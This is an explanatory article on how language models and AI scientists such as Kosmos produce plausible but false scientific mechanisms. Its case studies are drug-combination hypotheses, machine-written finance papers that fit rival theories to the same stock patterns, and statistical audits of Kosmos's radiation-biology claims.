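# Plausible but false scientific mechanisms generated by AI systems

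## What a scientific mechanism is and why a plausible one can be false

A scientific mechanism is an account of the parts and activities that bring about an effect. For example, a drug may reduce inflammation by blocking an enzyme. A plausible but false mechanism reads as well as a true one and fits common knowledge, but the effect comes about some other way or does not exist. Scientists have always proposed both true and false mechanisms. In the 2020s, language models, which are AI models trained to continue text, became a new source of both. So did "AI scientists", which are systems that use language models to propose hypotheses, analyse data and write up findings. These systems can produce an explanation in biology, medicine, physics or economics within seconds, without testing it. Some of their hypotheses have held up in the laboratory, but others were wrong in ways that a reader could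 not have seen from the text alone.

### Parts, activities and the links between them

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives the standard philosophical account. It defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting state to a final one. Its first example is the way one nerve cell passes a signal to the next. The first cell releases molecules called neurotransmitters, which drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, changing its electrical charge. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are the activities. Organisation matters too, because the two cells must be close enough for the molecules to cross the gap.

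In a mechanism A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity that explains how one step leads to the next. If nobody can name that activity, the explanation has a gap. Such gaps are easy to miss in prose. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, warns about filler words such as "activate", "inhibit" and "encode". These words are harmless when they mark work still to be done, or when the field already knows the activity they refer to. But when people forget that a word is a placeholder, they have only an illusion of understanding. For example, "Protein A activates pathway B, which drives disease C" reads like a mechanism even if nobody knows how A activates B.

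### How something could happen and how it does

An explanation can make sense of an effect and still be wrong. Machamer and colleagues give an example from the 1950s, when biologists did not yet know how a cell puts amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in the right order. The physicist George Gamow suggested that amino acids fit into holes in the DNA double helix. James Watson knew of evidence that proteins form in association with RNA, DNA's chemical relative, so he proposed that the holes were in RNA instead. The sequence of RNA bases would shape the holes, each hole would admit one kind of amino acid, and neighbouring amino acids would then bond into a chain. Although wrong, the proposal had suitable parts and activities and agreed with the evidence of the time.

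The idea that holes in RNA put a protein's amino acids in order was false. DNA sequences differ a great deal between species, but biochemists found that the RNA in ribosomes, which contain most of a cell's RNA, is very similar from one species to another. Its holes could hardly differ enough to make such different proteins. The real mechanism needed two kinds of RNA that nobody had yet identified, and it orders the amino acids through weak chemical bonds between bases.

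In Craver's general distinction, a how-possibly model is a loosely constrained conjecture about parts and activities that would produce the effect if they existed, and a how-actually model describes the parts and activities that do produce it. How-plausibly models lie between them and fit the known constraints to varying degrees. The holes in RNA were a how-plausibly model. The difference matters because people use mechanisms to decide what to do next. Someone who knows how an effect comes about can predict what will happen when conditions change, while someone with a merely possible account may predict the familiar cases correctly and get the first unfamiliar one wrong.

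### Plausibility in medicine

In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before treating an association, such as the one between smoking and lung cancer, as cause and effect. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* points out that the list became famous as a checklist, though Hill never meant it as one. One of the nine was biological plausibility. Hill wrote that a plausible mechanism helps but that nobody can demand one, because what counts as plausible depends on the biological knowledge of the day.

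Hill thought mechanisms mattered. *Protocol*, a plan for a systematic review of research on face masks, recounts that his own randomised trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis favoured the drug, but that he did not consider the matter settled, because evidence on how bacteria become resistant counted against a lasting benefit. A 2021 commentary, *Epidemiology and biological plausibility in assessing causality*, argues that plausibility bears on whether a cause is real, but that it comes from outside the epidemiological study and cannot show that the study is valid.

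Hill's warning concerned true causes that biology could not yet explain. The opposite error is to have an excellent explanation for a benefit that does not exist, as happened in cardiology. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors who had frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Extra beats can set off a fatal rhythm, and drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress extra beats. Many doctors therefore expected the drugs to save lives and prescribed them before anyone had run a trial large enough to measure their effect on deaths.

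The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this reasoning under favourable conditions, since it randomised only patients whose extra beats had already responded to one of the drugs. The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms early, in 1989. Debra Echt and colleagues published the full count in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, more than twice the rate on placebo, where 26 of 743 had died. The drugs did suppress extra beats, so the first link in the chain was sound. The link from fewer extra beats to fewer deaths failed, and people could not have discovered this by rereading the argument.

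### How a language model produces an explanation

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question such as why a drug slows the growth of certain cells, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text, several hundred times for a page of explanation. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, including scientific papers, and then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers. Newer models also write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and agents (models that run tools over many steps) can first search papers or run code. Those steps can catch mistakes, but only if the search or the code is relevant to the mechanism.

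No step in the basic loop checks the sentence against the cell. Hallucination is false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook-style review, traces it first to this training objective. The model learns to produce a plausible continuation, and when it lacks the answer, the most probable continuation is still fluent and confident. Errors in the training text add to the problem, and so does training on human preferences, since people do not always prefer the truth. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) finds the same pattern in translation and summarising systems that predate chatbots, which also produced fluent text with too little basis in their source.

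An observation supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Clumsy prose used to be weak evidence against a proposed mechanism, because people who did not understand a mechanism often wrote about it badly. If a model writes true and false mechanisms equally well, the quality of its prose is no longer evidence either way. In the survey *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026), a pioneer of laboratory automation, calls the link between linguistic plausibility and truth weak and identifies this as the main weakness of language models as a source of hypotheses.

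In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had a language model tune a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, and explain each time why its choice should make the code faster. The choices helped 72% of the time, but the stated reason matched the hardware measurements 41% of the time. In one series, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 explained a gain by saying that the processor was failing less often to find data in its fast memory, the cache. The code did run up to 1.3% faster, but the cache miss rate stayed at about 22.2% throughout.

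The result reversed in another task, adjusting a neural network's training settings. The model could see the relevant quantities directly, and its explanations matched the measurements 90% of the time, while its actions helped only 60% of the time. The rate of false explanations therefore varies by task, and they seem to be more common where the causes are hidden, though two tasks cannot establish that as a rule. The scoring is also rough. An explanation counts as a match when the predicted measurement moves, which can happen by coincidence, and Chacón Sartori allows for an error of 10 to 15 percentage points.

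A mechanism's agreement with the published literature is better evidence than fluency, but weaker than it seems. The model learned from that literature, so the agreement is partly repetition and does not independently confirm the mechanism. The literature is also so large that it contains a path between almost any two concepts, and King notes that most such paths are meaningless. Training on more scientific text does not solve the problem by itself. Meta's 2022 model Galactica learned from about 48 million scientific papers and other reference materials, but it produced authoritative-sounding falsehoods and made-up references. Meta withdrew the public demonstration shortly after release.

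### Four kinds of failure

AI-written mechanisms go wrong in at least four ways, and each needs a different check. One early experiment illustrates three of them. In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for pairs of drugs that would together harm a line of breast cancer cells and spare a line of non-cancerous breast cells. The model proposed twelve pairs of drugs for other conditions and gave a one-sentence mechanism for each pair. The team tested the pairs on cells in the laboratory and scored them. A positive score meant that a pair did more than the better of its two drugs alone.

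A model can give the wrong explanation of a real effect. The pair with the highest score in the first round combined itraconazole, an antifungal drug, with atenolol, a blood-pressure drug. The team did not include this pair in its second round, so the evidence for the effect comes only from the first screen. GPT-4 proposed that atenolol would strengthen itraconazole's disruption of the cell membrane. Itraconazole does damage the membranes of fungi, by blocking the production of ergosterol, but mammalian cells do not make ergosterol. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether they do, it correctly answered no, but its explanation had not taken this into account. Only a test of the intermediate step, here the state of the membrane, can expose this kind of error, because the predicted outcome can occur even when the explanation is wrong.

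A model can also explain an effect that does not exist. GPT-4 proposed that cimetidine would strengthen the action of disulfiram, a drug against alcoholism, by reducing stomach acid. The test used breast cells in a dish, where stomach acid plays no part, and the pair scored −3.06. As a hypothesis awaiting a test, this was an ordinary wrong prediction. It would have become a false mechanism if someone had asserted it as fact, or had mistaken noise in the data for the predicted effect and used GPT-4's reason to explain it. Researchers can avoid this by establishing that an effect exists before discussing its cause.

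Some explanations contain an invented entity: a gene, a molecular structure or a supporting paper that does not exist. The problem extends beyond language models. The developers of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules, reported that it may invent plausible-looking structure in regions of a protein that have none. A database search will expose an invented paper or gene name, but ruling out an invented structure can require laboratory experiments.

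The last failure is presenting an old idea as new. The mechanism may be true, but the claim of discovery is false, and a successful experiment only confirms what somebody already knew. In the final round of the breast cancer study, the researchers asked GPT-4 what to test next. One of its three suggestions was quinacrine with celecoxib, a pair they had already tested in the first round, where it scored below zero. The researchers could recognize the repeat from their own records, but finding earlier work published in an unfamiliar journal under different terms takes a proper literature search.

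### Is a hallucination just a conjecture?

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues are less concerned. They accept that hallucinated facts and inferences have no place in science, but they argue that a hypothesis may or may not be true, which is settled by laboratory tests. On this view, a hallucination is a conjecture whose unusual origin has no bearing on whether it survives testing. Their best evidence comes from their own study, in which three of the twelve first-round drug pairs scored above the established cancer-drug combinations used as controls, even though some of the biology in the explanations was wrong.

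Burger (2026), in *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology*, adds that a fanciful hypothesis from a machine does little more damage than a student's mistaken hunch, because the laboratory loses some time and money but testing stops the error. He also doubts that AI can give creative answers without hallucinated ones. Producing something new means going beyond what the data determine, which can lead to either kind of answer, and there is no clear boundary between them.

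Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, accepts part of this. He criticises filters that discard every output far from the training data, because they would discard real discoveries too. But he denies that later testing is the main safeguard, since scientists do not treat AI output as blind guesswork. They use AlphaFold's predicted structures to choose experiments, and backcountry skiers rely on forecasts that draw on GenCast, an AI weather model, before anyone knows whether it will snow. Because people act on the output before it is tested, its reliability at that point matters.

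Rathkopf separates harmless errors from what he calls corrosive hallucinations, which meet two conditions. First, the error is disruptive, meaning that it changes a conclusion or a decision and is not a deliberate simplification such as a frictionless plane. Second, it is hard to anticipate, because researchers have no method for telling under what conditions it is likely. Most errors that researchers can anticipate are much less likely to mislead them. AlphaFold gives each part of a structure a confidence score, and low scores tend to mark hallucinated regions. GenCast produces many forecasts, and disagreement among them serves as a warning. Rathkopf concludes that corrosive errors are a real threat but not inevitable.

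His cases are specialised programs constrained by physical theory, and he leaves open whether general-purpose models can become as reliable. A mechanism described in prose usually has no comparable score. By his definition, this makes it more exposed, because a reader cannot tell which sentences to distrust.

The breast cancer study also shows that treating hallucinations as conjectures works only for what the experiment measures. The experiment tested the drug pairs but not the explanations for them. Itraconazole with atenolol passed even though the mechanism proposed for it was false, and a chemist who believed that explanation might have looked for other drugs that block ergosterol. To test the mechanism, someone has to derive a further prediction from it and check that as well.

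Testing a mechanism against data becomes even less reliable when the data include AI output. Burger distinguishes hallucinated ideas, which still have to be tested against real data, from hallucinated data, which can create a finding that nothing later contradicts. In an interview with Öz (2026), in *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*, he said that the usual danger is subtler than an obvious fabrication. Real measurements pass through a long chain of AI-assisted processing, and one step distorts a signal in a way the investigator has trouble noticing.

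### Four terms for judging claims

Researchers test a claimed effect against the null hypothesis that there is no effect, difference or relationship. To do this, they need a null model, which simulates what chance alone would produce. One common way to build it is to shuffle the labels "patient" and "healthy" at random many times and measure the difference between the two groups after each shuffle. If the shuffled data often show a difference as large as the one in the original data, there may be no effect for a mechanism to explain.

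A scientist, a statistical test or another language model can judge the claims. The judge's recall is the share of true claims it accepts, and its specificity is the share of false claims it rejects. If all the claims are well written, a judge that accepts every well-written mechanism has perfect recall but a specificity of zero.

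## Rival theories written for the same stock-market patterns

Figures in company accounts can help predict which stocks will do better than others. Finding such a pattern takes data and a computer, but explaining it is harder, because many things move prices and nobody can rerun the market with one of them removed. In *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, finance professors Novy-Marx and Velikov showed how easily a language model can supply an explanation. They searched for patterns, then had the model write several complete papers about each one, each with a different theory. Their working paper came out in January 2025, and the *Journal of Economic Literature* published a revised version, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, in March 2026.

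### From 31,460 candidates to about 95 patterns

The search began with 31,460 candidate predictors, or signals, built from a database of company accounts. Some were ratios of two items. Others divided one item's change since the previous year by another item's earlier value. Novy-Marx and Velikov removed near-duplicates and kept only signals with at least 30 stocks at every date, at least 30 years of history and data running to December 2023, which left 17,074.

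They then sorted stocks into ten groups by each candidate and compared the groups' returns. A candidate passed if the difference was more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens about 5% of the time when there is no real difference. About 850 candidates would be expected to pass by chance alone, but 7,102 did. Stricter tests, such as using larger groups and weighting stocks by company size so that tiny companies could not dominate the result, left 640. Of these, 183 still predicted returns after an adjustment for six well-known influences on stock prices, and 96 remained after a comparison with closely related published predictors. The working paper gives the total as 96, but its appendix lists 95 signals, and the published version gives 95.

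These patterns exist in the historical data, but some may be due to luck. The significance threshold stayed at 1.96 throughout, with no adjustment for the thousands of candidates tried. The signals also overlap: 59 of the 95 in the appendix measure a change in either common stock or long-term debt issuance, divided by some other item. The list therefore probably contains far fewer than 95 separate discoveries.

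### How the models wrote the papers

Software had already produced a standard report of test results for each signal. According to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*, the reports resembled published papers except that they contained no explanation for the pattern. In late 2023, Velikov realised that language models might be good at making up such explanations.

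In the January 2025 version, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo named each signal before any theories were written. It named the ratio of current assets to EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) "Operating Liquidity Margin". Some names were misleading. It called the change in a company's common stock, divided by what others owed the company, "Inventory Adjusted Cash Flow", although the formula contains neither inventory nor cash flow.

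Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote the text. The prompt for the introduction specified about 300 words on economic mechanisms linking the signal to returns, argued step by step from established theories, with two or three citations per paragraph. It included instructions to avoid speculation and to distinguish correlation from causation, but no option to answer that nobody knows the cause. The model was therefore almost certain to propose a mechanism, whatever the evidence.

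Claude wrote three papers per signal, 288 in all, which the working paper lists under the pen name "I. M. Harking". In a preliminary check, Novy-Marx and Velikov found that most citations of well-known papers were accurate, but that Claude occasionally invented references when citing more specific or recent work. They had not yet measured how often this happened.

For the published version, Novy-Marx and Velikov used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.1, and asked for four papers per signal. Three of the four had to follow a set framework: slow diffusion of information, production-based pricing or consumption-based pricing. They let the model choose the framework for the fourth. Penn State puts the output at 380 papers in roughly 12 hours, or about two minutes each.

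### One ratio, three theories

The table shows how each of the set frameworks could explain a hypothetical finding that companies with a high "Operating Liquidity Margin", the ratio of current assets to earnings, go on to earn higher returns. These explanations are illustrations and do not come from the generated papers.

| Framework | Why a high ratio could precede high returns | What else should then be true |
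|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion of information | Current assets and earnings appear in different parts of the accounts. Few investors combine them, so they undervalue companies that have built up stock ahead of rising demand. The price catches up as the news spreads. | The effect is strongest in small companies that few analysts follow, and it fades once investors learn about it. |
| Production-based pricing | Investors demand a high return from some companies, which makes new factories expensive to finance. These companies invest less and keep more of their assets in short-term form. | Companies with a high ratio build less, and the effect shrinks in a comparison of companies that invest equally. |
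| Consumption-based pricing | Companies with large inventories and many unpaid bills suffer when households cut spending. Investors accept that risk only in exchange for a higher average return. | These stocks do worse than others in recessions. |

All three theories fit the pattern, but they lead to different decisions. If investors have overlooked something, these stocks are a bargain until others notice. If the high return compensates for risk, the stocks are fairly priced, and buyers can expect heavy losses in a recession. The theories are also easy to reverse. If a high ratio had preceded low returns, a paper could have explained that short-term assets make a company safer, so investors accept lower returns.

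If each theory claims to be the whole explanation for a signal, at most one theory per signal can be true. In the January 2025 version, which has three papers for each of 96 signals, at least 192 of the 288 papers would contain a false mechanism. With four exclusive theories for each of 95 signals, the minimum is 285 out of 380. The free-choice paper may repeat one of the other three theories, but even if it always repeated a correct one, 190 of the 380 papers would be wrong. The actual numbers could be higher, since all the theories for a signal may be false.

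The count is valid only if the theories are mutually exclusive, and economic causes often are not. The slow spread of news and recession risk could each account for part of the same return. Several papers could then be partly right, and each would be wrong only where it presented its cause as the whole explanation.

The pattern itself cannot settle which theory is right. For two theories T₁ and T₂ and data D, Bayes' rule gives

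P(T₁ | D) / P(T₂ | D) = [P(D | T₁) / P(D | T₂)] × [P(T₁) / P(T₂)].

The term in the first brackets measures how much better T₁ predicts the data than T₂ does. If the model has fitted both theories to the same result, they predict it about equally well, so the term is close to 1 and the data barely change the odds between them. Only testing a further prediction on which they disagree, such as those in the last column of the table, can change the odds much.

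Novy-Marx and Velikov did not test which theory was true. In the working paper, they planned to check whether the hypotheses matched the results, for instance by seeing whether the data showed a stronger effect among small companies when a paper predicted one. They were also considering asking finance professors whether the mechanisms made economic sense. The experiment shows that a model can write several plausible theories for one pattern, but it did not measure how many were false.

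### HARKing by hand and by machine

In 1998, the psychologist Norbert Kerr introduced the term HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known") for presenting a theory made up after the fact as if it had been a prediction. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) points out that researchers can do this unintentionally, since people who know a result may come to believe that they expected it. HARKing misleads readers because a successful prediction is good evidence for a theory only if the prediction could have failed, and a theory written to fit a known result could not have failed to match it.

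Finance had this problem long before language models. Reviewers and editors often ask for an "economic story" for a new pattern, even when its discoverers are not the best people to explain it. Novy-Marx and Velikov cite evidence that predictors from peer-reviewed papers and predictors found by data mining both keep only about half of their predictive power on later data. The theories in those papers thus seem to have added little to the reliability of the patterns.

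Researchers used to need weeks or months to read the literature, construct an argument and write it up, so they rarely produced three theories for one result. In the first version, Novy-Marx and Velikov's model wrote each paper in less than a minute. An author can now generate several theories, submit the one that a journal is most likely to accept and never mention the others. Small changes to a prompt can produce a very different theory, so the author can also keep adjusting it until a suitable one appears. A reader who sees only the submitted theory cannot tell whether the same software produced rivals that were just as convincing.

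Papers that are easy to generate also distort other signs of quality, such as citation counts. Every generated paper cited Novy-Marx at least three times and Velikov at least four times. If Google Scholar indexed all 288 as separate papers, the two would gain at least 864 and 1,152 citations, respectively. Novy-Marx and Velikov imagine whole fictitious fields of generated papers that cite one another. Reviewers, already short of time, would have to sort through these papers.

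### When a theory made afterwards is legitimate

Novy-Marx and Velikov do not think that theories must always come before data. According to legend, Newton saw an apple fall before he thought of universal gravitation, and his theory then explained the tides and planetary motion. *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing* (2025) makes a similar case with a formal model, in which a theory devised after the results is still falsifiable if somebody later tests it on new data. It attributes part of the confusion to Kerr, who wrote in a heading that such hypotheses fail the philosopher Karl Popper's requirement that a hypothesis be open to disproof, but limited this claim in the text to a "narrow, temporal sense".

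This defence covers Newton's theory because it made predictions far beyond the falling apple, but it does not cover a generated paper that predicts nothing beyond the pattern it set out to explain. Novy-Marx and Velikov therefore propose judging an economic story partly by the new predictions it makes, and they want authors to disclose how they used AI.

They also see honest uses for the method. It could open research to people with fewer resources, and the tools that make data mining easy also make it easier to repeat other people's analyses and check whether a result holds under different analytical choices. Velikov expects researchers' jobs to change rather than disappear, and thinks those who understand these systems will do better research. One honest use that follows directly from the experiment is to publish all the rival theories together, with the predictions that distinguish them,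 and then test those predictions.

### Preregistration and new data

The usual remedy for HARKing is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before a study begins. Anyone can then compare the finished paper with the plan. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* adds that this works only if the plan is detailed enough.

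Preregistration works best when the data do not exist yet. Decades of stock prices and company accounts are already available, so a researcher can find a pattern, have an AI model explain it and only then register the explanation as a hypothesis. Waiting for new returns avoids this, but it is slow. A steady effect's distance from zero, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the length of the record. An effect that is three standard errors from zero after 30 years would on average reach only about 1.2 in five new years, even if it kept its full strength.

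A quicker option is to lock away part of the existing data. In *Hard to Fool*, Zhang (2026) built a system in which a language model proposes trading strategies and fixed code tests them in three successive periods. The code can open the last period only once, and it permanently records every attempt, including failures. One strategy had an exceptionally high Sharpe ratio (return per unit of risk) near 3 in the first two periods, but only 0.26 in the last. Any explanation of its success written after the second period would have described an effect that then almost vanished. Most of the other hypotheses failed too, though two results passed the tests that Zhang had registered in advance. Locked data can expose a false pattern, but a false explanation of a real pattern would still pass. The model may also have read about the locked period during training.

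Preregistration is weaker still when a language model produces the data. Researchers now use models to classify thousands of documents and then run statistical tests on the labels. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) warns of "PARKing" ("Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes"), in which a researcher rewords the prompt until the labels support the hypothesis. Registering the final prompt does not prevent this, because the researcher can try every version in private first. Some statistical tests stay valid when researchers look at the data repeatedly, but they cannot correct for unreported attempts.

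Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose preregistering an analysis for a model that does not exist yet. The researcher finalizes the procedure using current models, publishes it with rules for which future models qualify, and runs it on the first qualifying model released. Because that model is not available when the procedure is published, the researcher cannot adjust the prompts to suit it.

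The team tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots, as written by a person or by AI. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day was lower in calories. The second day was lower in about half the pairs. The team ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on each of 20 models. They counted a false finding when a combination led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or to pick the second day at least 53% of the time. When they reran each of these combinations on the next model, 17 of 23 false findings disappeared in the first task and 32 of 44 in the second.

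The team followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on March 25, 2026, and xAI released Grok 4.20 six days later. Six of the seven false findings from the previous model did not recur. Real effects that the team had added to the diary data survived the change of model about as well as they survived a second measurement with the same model. The wait is short, with a median of 10.3 days between a randomly chosen date and the next model release.

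The result is encouraging, but most of the false findings were small. With 100 diaries, a conventional significance test requires the second day to come out lower 59% of the time, and only two runs reached that level. A new model can also introduce new errors, as Grok 4.20 did on the diaries, where it produced false findings with two combinations that had produced none with the previous model. Because releases are frequent, a determined researcher could also register many analyses and report only the one that worked, unless all the registrations were public.

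The protocol of Thomas and colleagues is useful when the data are the model's answers. It would not have helped with the stock-market papers, where the data were decades of stock prices and company accounts. The pattern in those data would be the same for a newer model, which could write a fifth theory to fit it.

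## Three claims by the AI scientist Kosmos, tested against random genes

Novy-Marx and Velikov found their stock-market patterns first and then had a language model explain them, whereas the AI scientist Kosmos both searches a dataset for patterns and proposes mechanisms for them. Edison Scientific released Kosmos in November 2025 as the successor to Robin, an earlier AI scientist from the same group. That month, Nusrat and Nusrat tested three of Kosmos's claims about radiation biology in *When AI Does Science* (2025) by comparing the genes it had named with genes picked at random. They judged one claim well supported, one false and one uncertain, but the first two verdicts are stronger than their tests justify.

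### Agents, a shared record and cited reports

A scientist gives Kosmos a research objective and a dataset, and Kosmos then works in cycles for up to 12 hours in total (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). In each cycle, it assigns up to ten tasks to data-analysis agents, which write and run code on the dataset, and literature agents, which find and read papers. Kosmos adds summaries of the results to a shared record, which its developers call a world model, and uses the record to choose the next tasks. In an average run, it runs 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. At the end, it writes three or four reports in which every statement cites either a paper or a notebook containing the code and its output.

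These citations let a reader trace a claim to its source, but checking them all is slow. Each discovery comes with about 25 claims from eight or nine agent tasks, and Mitchener and colleagues know of no reliable automated way to check whether a claim is accurate, new and important.

A citation may also support only part of a mechanism. In one of the seven discoveries that Mitchener and colleagues present, Kosmos looked for proteins that affect scarring of the heart muscle. It singled out SOD2, an antioxidant enzyme, as did human researchers in a separate analysis. Each analysis identified 32 proteins, 31 of which were the same. Kosmos then proposed that a genetic variant changes the amount of SOD2 by disrupting a site where a small RNA molecule, miR-222, binds. The statistical result was reproducible, but this step in the mechanism had little support because the variant does not overlap any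 site where current databases predict that miR-222 binds.

Another discovery held up better. Kosmos found that flippase genes become less active with age in certain nerve cells of the entorhinal cortex, a brain region that Alzheimer's disease affects early. Flippases are enzymes that help keep a fatty molecule, phosphatidylserine, on the inner side of the cell membrane. On the outer side, it acts as an "eat me" signal to microglia, the brain's immune cells. Kosmos proposed that ageing nerve cells display this signal and that microglia then remove them. Mitchener and colleagues found the same changes in gene activity in an independent mouse dataset, and a similar trend in people with Alzheimer's disease. But these data do not show where phosphatidylserine sits in the membrane, so it was still a hypothesis that ageing nerve cells display the signal.

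### Why accuracy fell when Kosmos combined results

Mitchener and colleagues asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three Kosmos reports without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The experts supported 79.4% of the statements overall, but the share varied by type of statement. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | What the experts did | Supported |
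|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Tried to reproduce the result with their own code | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Literature | Looked for support in published research | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Synthesis | Judged whether the inference was reasonable, assuming that the results were correct | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |

The drop at synthesis matters because most mechanisms appear there. A data analysis can show that two quantities rise together, and a paper can show that one affects the other in another tissue. Saying that the same process explains the new data is a further inference, and the experts rejected about four in ten such inferences.

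One rejected statement came from a study of mice in a cold, torpor-like state. In their brains, one type of membrane fat made up 31.0% of its class, compared with 30.0% in mice kept warm. Kosmos called the difference a "thermoadaptive mechanism" that could help membranes keep working in the cold. The expert doubted that such a small difference meant anything, especially since untreated mice fell in between, at 30.6%.

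The experts behind the 57.9% figure judged only whether each inference was reasonable, not whether the mechanism was true. They could therefore accept a false mechanism that fitted the results, or reject a true one because the report gave too little evidence for it. The sample was also only 19 statements, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and their evaluators noted that it tends to overstate its claims. In the launch announcement, *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) add that longer runs are more likely to pursue spurious correlations. A longer search gives Kosmos more chances to find a real effect, but it also turns up more accidental patterns for Kosmos to explain.

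### DNA damage, p53 and 10,000 random gene sets

Nusrat and Nusrat first tested a claim about p53, a protein that switches on protective genes when radiation damages a cell's DNA. Kosmos proposed that a cell line's capacity to respond to DNA damage, measured before irradiation, predicts how strongly its p53 system reacts afterwards. The idea is plausible because the proteins that detect damage signal p53.

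Nusrat and Nusrat tested it on public data in five steps:

1. For each of four human cell lines, they averaged the activity of the five DNA damage genes that Kosmos had named, before any radiation.
2. They averaged the change in activity of nine genes that p53 controls, six hours after irradiation.
3. They calculated the rank correlation between the two averages across the four lines. It was −0.40, so lines with more active damage genes had, if anything, a weaker p53 response.
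4. They replaced the five named genes with five random ones and repeated the calculation, 10,000 times in all.
5. They counted how often a random set gave a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.40. This happened 75.6% of the time.

The share in the last step is an empirical p-value. If it is very small, the named genes stand out from the rest. Here, three quarters of the random sets did at least as well as the five named genes, so the data give no reason to think these five are special.

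Nusrat and Nusrat call the claim refuted, but four cell lines can hardly refute anything. For n cell lines, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a line's two ranks. Four lines can come in only 24 orders, and 18 of these, or 75%, give a correlation of at least 0.40 in either direction. The 10,000 random gene sets produced almost exactly this share, so the result mostly reflects the number of cell lines.

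By the same arithmetic, the claim could not have passed the usual 5% threshold. Only two of the 24 possible orders give a perfect correlation of 1 or −1, so even a perfect match between damage genes and p53 response would arise by chance 8.3% of the time. The data also cannot rule out a strong relationship. A standard approximation, which is rough for so few lines, puts the true correlation between −0.98 and 0.91.

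The mechanism is therefore unsupported, but it has not been proven false. According to Nusrat and Nusrat, Kosmos had presented the correlation as an interesting discovery. That was a mistake even if the mechanism is true, and a reader could have caught it by counting the cell lines.

### CDO1 and the data that suggested it

In its second claim, about 16 breast cancer cell lines, Kosmos named two genes, OGT and CDO1, as upstream regulators, meaning that their activity before irradiation would help determine how strongly other genes respond to it. OGT encodes an enzyme that attaches a sugar to proteins, and CDO1 encodes an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid cysteine.

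Nusrat and Nusrat selected the 250 genes whose response to radiation varied most between the cell lines and sorted them into three clusters. Kosmos had linked OGT to the cluster that radiation suppressed most and CDO1 to the one it activated most. For each pair, they correlated the gene's starting activity with the cluster's average response, then did the same for 10,000 random genes.

OGT had a correlation of 0.23, and 34.1% of random genes did at least as well (p = 0.341), so that correlation was not unusual. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70, which only 39 of the 10,000 random genes matched (p = 0.0039). Nusrat and Nusrat therefore consider CDO1 a well-supported discovery.

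Nusrat and Nusrat calculated that p-value from the same dataset that Kosmos had analysed. If Kosmos chose CDO1 because of its high correlation, the audit only confirmed the observation that had suggested the claim. The p-value would be convincing if somebody had named CDO1 before looking at the data.

The size of this problem depends on how many genes Kosmos examined. If each gene has a 0.0039 chance of doing as well as CDO1, and the genes vary independently, the chance that at least one of m genes does so is 1 − (1 − 0.0039)ᵐ.

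| Genes examined before choosing | Chance that at least one does as well as CDO1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 4% |
| 100 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

The chance that at least one random gene does as well as CDO1 passes 5% once 14 genes are tested. In a scan of all 20,000 or so human protein-coding genes, about 78 would do as well. These figures are rough because genes in the same pathway tend to vary together.

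Nusrat and Nusrat do not explain how Kosmos arrived at CDO1, but they suggest that published research on metabolism and stress may have guided it. The correlation is good evidence that CDO1 predicts the response if Kosmos picked the gene from the literature alone, but weak evidence if it scanned thousands of genes and then looked for papers about one of the most strongly correlated. In the second case, the biological explanation is HARKing. The finished text could read the same either way, though the notebooks behind it should show how many genes Kosmos examined.

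Researchers can correct for such a search by including it in the null model. They would repeatedly shuffle the radiation responses among the cell lines, rerun the whole search and record the best correlation. They would then compare CDO1's correlation with these best correlations instead of with that of a typical random gene. If the search was a simple scan, repeating it would take little compute. Rerunning Kosmos itself for 1,000 shuffles would cost $200,000 at the launch price of $200 a run given by Rodriques and Hinks.

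A simpler test is to measure CDO1 in cell lines that Kosmos has never analysed. This would check only one gene, so it would need no correction for searching through many. Nusrat and Nusrat agree that independent data or an experiment would be better than their own test.

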